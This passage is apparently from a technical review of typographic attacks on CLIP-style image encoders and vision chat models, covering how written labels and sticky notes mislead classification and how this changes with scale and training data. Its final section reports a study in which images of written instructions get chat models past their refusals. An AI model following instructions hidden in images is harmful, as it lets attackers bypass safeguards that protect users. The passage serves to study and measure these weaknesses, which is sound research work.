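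Chat models can be given direct instructions, but these also have limited effect. Qwen2-VL, one of the models in the Stroop study, gave the right ink colour for 60.0% of the conflicting images when the researchers asked for it, but only 31.1% when they told it to ignore the written word. With other wordings, accuracy ranged from 24% to 97%. A clear question can therefore help a great deal, but it is hard to predict which wording will work.

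### When the object has more influence

Text doesn't always decide the answer. CLIP-style models still chose the object in most of the photographs with sticky notes, and painting over the text in some LAION images raises those images' CLIP scores. *Reading Isn't Believing* (Noever and Miller Noever, 2021) reports that CLIP was more than 98% confident that an apple with the word "bee" on it was a bee. In the same paper, a small "bike" on a photograph of a Model T car only made CLIP less certain about the car, but larger text changed its answer.

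The title of the children's book *Charlotte's Web*, written on a picture of a garden spider, had little effect either, perhaps because it doesn't name a rival category. CLIP gave "garden spider" a probability of 81%. Misspelling prevented the error in one example but not in another. These are individual examples without success rates, so they can show that an effect is possible but not how common it is.

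Probes of Vision Transformers show that most information about a written word reaches the summary token late. The word can still change the answer because of how much it adds to the final score. Noever and Miller Noever conclude that CLIP tends to read first and look later, but as a description of what happens inside the network, this is nearly the reverse of what the probes show.

### Word interference in people

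People also find it hard to ignore words. In the Stroop test, a conflicting word makes them slower and less accurate at naming the ink colour. OpenAI's researchers compare this effect with typographic attacks, but note that a person can take longer over a difficult example. CLIP processes every image in the same number of steps, so difficulty can only make it less accurate.

CLIP also fails much more seriously than people do. A person who reads "iPod" on an apple can report both the word and the fruit. When asked for a word's ink colour, people respond more slowly because of the interference but are usually right, while CLIP's accuracy is low. The human results suggest that any system skilled at reading may have some trouble ignoring words, but they don't explain why words have so much influence in CLIP. Apple's filtered model shows that this influence depends heavily on the training data.

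### When the label should count

In many pictures, the written word is the best evidence of what the object is. Shampoo and conditioner often come in identical opaque bottles, so a person would also read the label to tell them apart. The same is true of book covers, shop signs and brands. In one logo example from *Reading Isn't Believing*, CLIP gave an answer related to planes because of the text in an airline's logo, although the picture contained no plane. Without the text, CLIP could not identify the logo's subject.

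It makes sense to rely on a label only when the object's appearance leaves the choice open, and CLIP's scores partly follow this rule. If two bottles look alike, their captions score about the same on appearance, so even a small contribution from the label determines which caption scores higher. An apple looks nothing like an iPod, so an "iPod" label on it has to make up a larger difference. Large, clear lettering often can, because the score doesn't require the object to look like an iPod.

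## How reading and its pull on classification change with scale

A larger model should be better at both recognising the apple and reading the label, so it isn't obvious which will influence its answer more. "Larger" can also mean that the encoder has more parameters, takes higher-resolution images, or trains on more image-caption pairs, and a bigger dataset usually contains a different mix of pairs too. Released models tend to differ in several of these ways at once.

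### Four things that can grow

An encoder with few parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, can represent only a limited number of dog breeds, landmarks and letter shapes, and training favours whatever lowers the loss most. More parameters could let an encoder learn reading skills that a small one never learns.

The level of detail depends on the input resolution and, in a Vision Transformer, on the patch size. In the name ViT-B/32, B means the encoder is the base size (L means large), and 32 is the width of each patch in pixels. ViT-B/32 divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into 49 patches, ViT-B/16 into 196 and ViT-L/14 into 256.

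Large patches make small letters harder to read. In a 20-character title that spans the image, each letter is about 11 pixels wide, so a 32-pixel patch contains about three of them. A colour patch that size has 3,072 numbers, which a base-size encoder compresses to 768 in its first step. A 16-pixel patch has exactly 768, so the same step need not lose any information. A higher input resolution also helps, because it spreads each letter over more pixels and patches.

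The number of training pairs matters most for rare words. A word that occurs in one caption per 10 million appears about 13 times in a collection of 128 million pairs and about 130 times in one of 1.28 billion. The mix of pairs determines how many of those captions belong to images that contain the word as visible text.

### Model size and reading at OpenAI

OpenAI trained each CLIP model for 32 passes through the same 400 million image-text pairs, so differences in data can't explain why some read better. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* gives linear-probe results for film-review sentences from SST-2, rendered as images, and for Hateful Memes. Guessing would score 50 on either. RN50x4 and RN50x16 are ResNets that use about 4 and 16 times as much compute as RN50.

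| Model | Review sentences | Hateful Memes | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| RN50 | 72.6 | 65.7 | 73.3 |
| RN101 | 73.3 | 68.2 | 75.7 |
| RN50x4 | 76.6 | 68.0 | 78.2 |
| RN50x16 | 80.0 | 71.1 | 81.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.5 | 70.3 | 80.2 |
| ViT-L/14 | 80.8 | 76.2 | 83.9 |

Measured by the drop in errors, CLIP's reading improves with scale about as fast as its object recognition. From RN50 to RN50x16, errors fall by 27% on the review sentences and 31% on ImageNet. From ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14, they fall by 22% on the review sentences and 19% on ImageNet.

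The table doesn't isolate the effect of parameter count. OpenAI increased the width, depth and input resolution of the larger ResNets together, so RN50x16 also receives more pixels per letter than RN50. ViT-L/14 has slightly smaller patches than ViT-B/16 as well as more parameters.

A model can get better at recognizing objects without learning to read. One of the models OpenAI compared with CLIP, an EfficientNet trained to classify images, scored 88.3% on ImageNet, higher than any CLIP model, but only 55.2% on the review sentences.

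The review scores may also be approaching a limit. RN50x16, ViT-L/14 and a version of ViT-L/14 with 336-pixel input all scored between 80% and 81%. With 1,821 test sentences, the margin of error is almost 2 points, so these scores are practically equal. The text classifier that ignores word order also scored 80%, and CLIP may do no better because even its larger encoders haven't learned to combine the words they recognise.

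Zero-shot results follow model size less closely. ViT-B/16 classified 59.8% of the review sentences correctly and ViT-L/14 64.0%. RN101 got 64.2%, although it classifies ImageNet photographs less accurately than either. On Hateful Memes, RN50x4 (58.3) and RN50x16 (58.9) scored lower than the smaller RN101 (61.1).

The 336-pixel model comes closest to a controlled test of resolution because OpenAI made it by fine-tuning ViT-L/14 on larger images. Its zero-shot accuracy on the reviews was 67.9%, almost 4 points above the original's, while the probe result hardly changed. The higher resolution or the extra training seems to have improved the match between the sentences and the captions more than it added information about the words.

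### More training, and when notes begin to mislead

Lin and colleagues report results for models trained on two of DataComp's unfiltered pools. The average rendered-word score rose from 0.268 with 128 million pairs to 0.338 with 1.28 billion, and ImageNet accuracy rose from 17.6% to 45.9%.

The two models differ in patch size and batch size as well as data. *SCAM* lists the first as a ViT-B/32 and the second as a ViT-B/16 trained with batches twice as large. Some of the increase in the rendered-word score could therefore come from the smaller patches.

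*SCAM* tested DataComp models at four scales on its photographs of objects with sticky notes. The table gives the percentage accuracy, first with the writing covered and then with the handwritten word visible. The CLIP-filtered models were trained only on image-text pairs with high CLIP scores.

| Training samples | Model | Unfiltered, no writing | Unfiltered, with writing | CLIP-filtered, no writing | CLIP-filtered, with writing |
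|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 million | ViT-B/32 | 74.7 | 74.3 | 76.3 | 76.6 |
| 128 million | ViT-B/32 | 88.1 | 89.8 | 91.3 | 90.7 |
| 1.28 billion | ViT-B/16 | 98.0 | 88.7 | 98.5 | 71.2 |
| 13 billion | ViT-L/14 | 99.5 | 74.7 | 99.5 | 57.6 |

With up to 128 million training samples, the written word had almost no effect on accuracy, even for a model that recognised about nine objects in ten. It lowered accuracy by 9 points with 1.28 billion samples and by 25 points with 13 billion. This agrees with the finding in *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models* that reading appears abruptly after about 200 million samples.

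Filtering by CLIP score also made models no less resistant to the notes at the two smaller scales. At the two larger scales, the filtered models lost about 17 points more than the unfiltered ones. The text-heavy pairs that this filter tends to keep evidently make a model vulnerable only after enough training.

These results cast doubt on the rendered-word score of 0.268, which apparently belongs to the same 128-million-pair model that was unaffected by the sticky notes. That model may be able to read one large printed word on a blank background but not a small note in a cluttered room. Or much of the score may have nothing to do with reading, since the test includes no wrong captions. The same problem weakens the comparison with the model trained on 107 million pairs without detected text, which scored 0.163.

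### Separating patches from training

Some of the models that *SCAM* tested differ in only one or two respects. The next table shows by how many points the handwritten word lowered the accuracy of models trained on DataComp's recommended selection of pairs.

| Model | 128 million samples | 1.28 billion samples | 13 billion samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | −0.9 (a slight gain) | – | 19.6 |
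| ViT-B/16 | – | 18.1 | 30.8 |
| ViT-L/14 | – | – | 39.1 |

The three models in the last column trained on the same selection, with the same number of samples and batch size. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 differ essentially only in patch size, and the smaller patches added 11 points to the loss. ViT-L/14 lost another 8 points, which could come from its additional layers and parameters or its slightly smaller patches.

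Each row compares models of the same design. More training made both base models more vulnerable, but the longer runs also drew on a larger pool and used larger batches. Two ViT-g/14 models avoid the difference in pool because both were trained on LAION-2B, one with 12 billion samples and the other with 34 billion. Both recognised 99% of the objects when no writing was present. With handwritten notes, accuracy fell to 69.3% for the first and 61.9% for the second. The longer run again used batches about twice as large, which may have contributed, because a rare word is more useful when the model has more captions to choose from for each image.

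*SCAM* concludes that smaller patches generally make a model more vulnerable, but encoder size also varies in the table it uses as evidence. Its full results allow a better comparison. Each row below gives the accuracy of two base-size encoders, trained on the same collection, on the photographs with handwritten notes.

| Training collection | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 400 million pairs | 60.8% | 39.7% |
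| LAION-400M | 63.5% | 68.9% |
| MetaCLIP, 400 million pairs | 77.0% | 58.7% |
| MetaCLIP, full collection | 79.9% | 60.8% |
| LAION-2B | 74.7% | 69.2% |
| DataComp-1B | 79.3% | 68.4% |

With the writing covered, all twelve models scored between 96% and 99.2%, so they differ little in how well they recognise the objects. Smaller patches made the model easier to mislead in five of the six rows. The exception is LAION-400M, which *SCAM* doesn't explain. The printed notes show the same reversal, so it probably isn't an accident of the handwriting.

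Raising the input resolution has a mixed effect on accuracy. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 fell from 40.1% to 33.9% when its input grew from 224 to 336 pixels, while SigLIP's ViT-B/16 improved from 81.0% with 256-pixel input to 85.7% with 512-pixel input. Among models trained with CLIPA, a cheaper way of training CLIP models, the 336-pixel versions did slightly better than the originals at one model size and slightly worse at two others. The effect may vary because a higher resolution should make both the word and the object clearer.

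### The mix of pairs matters more than their number

The first three rows of the table also show how much the choice of training pairs matters. These ViT-B/16 models have the same design and were each trained on about 400 million pairs, but their accuracy on images with a handwritten note ranges from 39.7% to 68.9%. *SCAM* found that OpenAI's models did significantly worse than the others at every size. It is unknown whether the captions in OpenAI's training data repeat the words in images more often than those in the other collections.

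The ViT-B/16 trained on MetaCLIP, an attempt to reconstruct OpenAI's data, falls between the other two, 19 points above OpenAI's. If the reconstruction is close, some remaining difference in the data or training had a large effect.

Increasing the number of distinct pairs beyond 400 million has no consistent effect. Training on MetaCLIP's full collection raised accuracy on the notes by 2 to 3 points for its base models and about 5 points for its ViT-L/14. Moving from LAION-400M to LAION-2B raised ViT-B/32's accuracy by 11 points, left ViT-B/16's unchanged and lowered ViT-L/14's by 4. With 1,162 photographs, the margin of error for a single score is up to 3 points, so the smaller changes could be due to chance.

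### Larger encoders on the same data

Apple's experiment is a cleaner test of encoder size. Cao and colleagues trained ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 models on the same selections of image-text pairs, then measured their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on ImageNet-Atr, where each photograph has a wrong category name written on it.

| Training pairs | ViT-B/16, ordinary → wrong name | Drop | ViT-L/14, ordinary → wrong name | Drop |
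|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1.1 billion | 68.66% → 35.73% | 32.9 | 75.99% → 41.50% | 34.5 |
| Random 0.7 billion | 68.18% → 35.72% | 32.5 | 75.13% → 40.94% | 34.2 |
| 0.7 billion without text in the images | 70.77% → 68.78% | 2.0 | 76.29% → 74.55% | 1.7 |

Whether the larger model trained on all the pairs is more vulnerable depends on the measure. It loses 1.6 points more than the smaller one, but it gets more of the altered photographs right and keeps 55% of its original accuracy, compared with 52% for the smaller model. A difference this small is poor evidence for a trend in either direction, and the larger model also uses smaller patches (14 pixels instead of 16).

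The choice of training data has a far larger effect. For both encoders, removing images with text from the training data reduces the loss by more than 30 points. The larger encoder trained without those images gets nearly three quarters of the altered photographs right, so its size alone does not make it prefer the written name.

However, the benefit for ordinary photographs shrinks as the model grows. Compared with a random selection of the same size, training on images without text raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.6 points for ViT-B/16 and 1.2 points for ViT-L/14. Cao and colleagues suggest that a model with more capacity suffers more from losing part of its training data. Alternatively, learning to read may take up capacity that a small encoder would otherwise use to recognise objects, which would matter less in a large one.

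*SCAM* found no noticeable correlation between the number of parameters and accuracy with sticky notes across its 99 models. This is a weak test, because the models also differ in training data, patch size and resolution, which could hide an effect of size. Its LAION-2B models differ less. From smallest to largest, ViT-L/14 scored 62.5%, ViT-H/14 63.0%, ViT-g/14 61.9% and ViT-bigG/14 70.9%. Accuracy is about the same for the first three and clearly higher for ViT-bigG/14, but that model also trained on more samples and with larger batches.

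### Whether better readers are easier to mislead

A model can't be misled by the meaning of a word it can't read, which explains why the notes didn't mislead DataComp's small models. Among models that can read, reading ability is much less closely related to how much text misleads them.

Among OpenAI's ResNets, RN50x16 got more information from written sentences than the smaller RN50 but was less affected by printed words. The probe result on review sentences rose from 72.6% for RN50 to 80.0% for RN50x16, and accuracy on photographs with printed notes rose from 22.4% to 34.2%. With handwritten notes, accuracy hardly changed, from 36.6% to 37.1%.

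Two ViT-B/32 models also provide tentative evidence that the model that reads better can be the more reliable classifier. OpenCLIP's version had a higher rendered-word score than OpenAI's, though the two scores are not strictly comparable, and it named the object in 74.7% of the photographs with notes, compared with 60.8% for OpenAI's.

The arithmetic of CLIP scores allows for this. In a choice between two labels, and if the writing raises only the score of the label it names, the written word wins when

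increase from the writing > lead of the object's label without the writing

Scale can change both how strongly a model favours the correct object and how strongly it responds to a written word, but a test of reading measures only the second. Suppose an unlabelled apple scores 0.08 higher with "apple" than with "iPod", and a paper label adds 0.09 to the "iPod" score, so the model answers "iPod". If a larger model raises the apple's lead to 0.12 and the label's effect to 0.11, it answers "apple" even though it responds more strongly to the word.

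The DataComp models show that the effect of the writing can also grow faster than the lead. ViT-B/16 models were about 98% accurate with the writing covered after 1.28 billion samples, so accuracy on these photographs could show little further improvement. As training continued, their accuracy on the photographs with notes fell.

### Newer encoders

The first SigLIP models are among the least vulnerable in *SCAM*. Those trained on Google's WebLI collection scored between 81% and 90% on images with handwritten notes, while OpenAI's CLIP models scored between 32% and 61%. SigLIP uses a different loss, which treats each image-caption combination as a separate match or mismatch, so the captions in a batch don't compete for probability. But the training data also differ, so these results can't show that the loss is responsible.

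*SCAM* tries to separate the two by comparing SigLIP and CLIP models trained on the same multilingual captions. SigLIP averaged 75.8% and CLIP 69.0%, but there were only two models of each kind. Nearly all the difference comes from the larger pair, where SigLIP scored 73.9% and CLIP 61.4%. In the smaller pair, SigLIP was only 1 point ahead and had lost more accuracy than CLIP compared with the photographs without writing. This is too little evidence to attribute SigLIP's advantage to its architecture.

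SigLIP-2, the 2025 successor to SigLIP, may have a similar problem with written words. In the Stroop experiments, it identified every colour word but named the ink colour less often than chance when the word and ink conflicted. Naming an ink colour is a different task from naming an object beside a note, so this result doesn't show that SigLIP-2 is more vulnerable than the first SigLIP. *SCAM* didn't test SigLIP-2 or two other recent encoders, Meta's Perception Encoder and MetaCLIP 2.

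### Encoders inside chat models

In a chat model, the encoder's output goes to a language model, which produces the answer and can also be made larger. The LLaVA models in *SCAM*, which share OpenAI's image encoder, chose the right object in 58% of the photographs with handwritten notes when the language model had 7 or 13 billion parameters, and in 85% when it had 34 billion. Google's Gemma 3 models followed a similar pattern, scoring 58% at 4 billion parameters, 52% at 12 billion and 82% at 27 billion.

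Size alone can't explain the results, since accuracy didn't improve at the middle size in either family. Llama 3.2 Vision, with 90 billion parameters, scored 71%, well below the 34-billion LLaVA. A LLaVA variant built on the 8-billion Llama 3 scored 39.5%, below the 7-billion LLaVA. Language models of different sizes often differ in training too.

*SCAM* also reports that larger language models improved LLaVA's results on tests of reading text in images, so in these systems the models that read better were also less vulnerable. A chat model can use what it reads to recognise that a sticky note is a separate object, while in zero-shot CLIP the word can only raise or lower a caption's score.

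A more resistant image encoder doesn't necessarily make the whole system more resistant. *SCAM* trained a LLaVA model with a CLIPA encoder in place of OpenAI's, keeping the language model and training data the same. On its own, the CLIPA encoder scored 74.8% on the photographs with notes, compared with 33.9% for OpenAI's. But the new LLaVA was not clearly more resistant, and its general performance fell. If the language model can already use information that the CLIP score doesn't reflect, the encoders' scores are a poor guide to how useful their features are.

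Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, studied a different problem, in which pictures of written instructions lead chat models to do things they should refuse. They drew the instructions in letters of 6 to 28 pixels and used two separate embedding models to measure the distance between each picture and its text. The attacks worked more often at font sizes where this distance was smaller, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.93.

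For embeddings of length 1, the distance d is related to cosine similarity by

d² = 2 − 2 × cosine similarity

In one embedding model, the average distance fell from 1.265 at the smallest font size to 1.090 at the largest, which corresponds to similarity rising from about 0.20 to 0.41. Most of the change in success rates came between 6 and 12 pixels, where the letters became legible. Larger letters further reduced the distance but had little more effect on success rates.

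The correlations compare font sizes within each chat model, so they don't show that an encoder that reads text better makes a system easier to attack. At the same font size, with the same pictures and therefore the same distances, attacks succeeded less than 8% of the time on GPT-4o and more than 70% of the time on Mistral Large 3.
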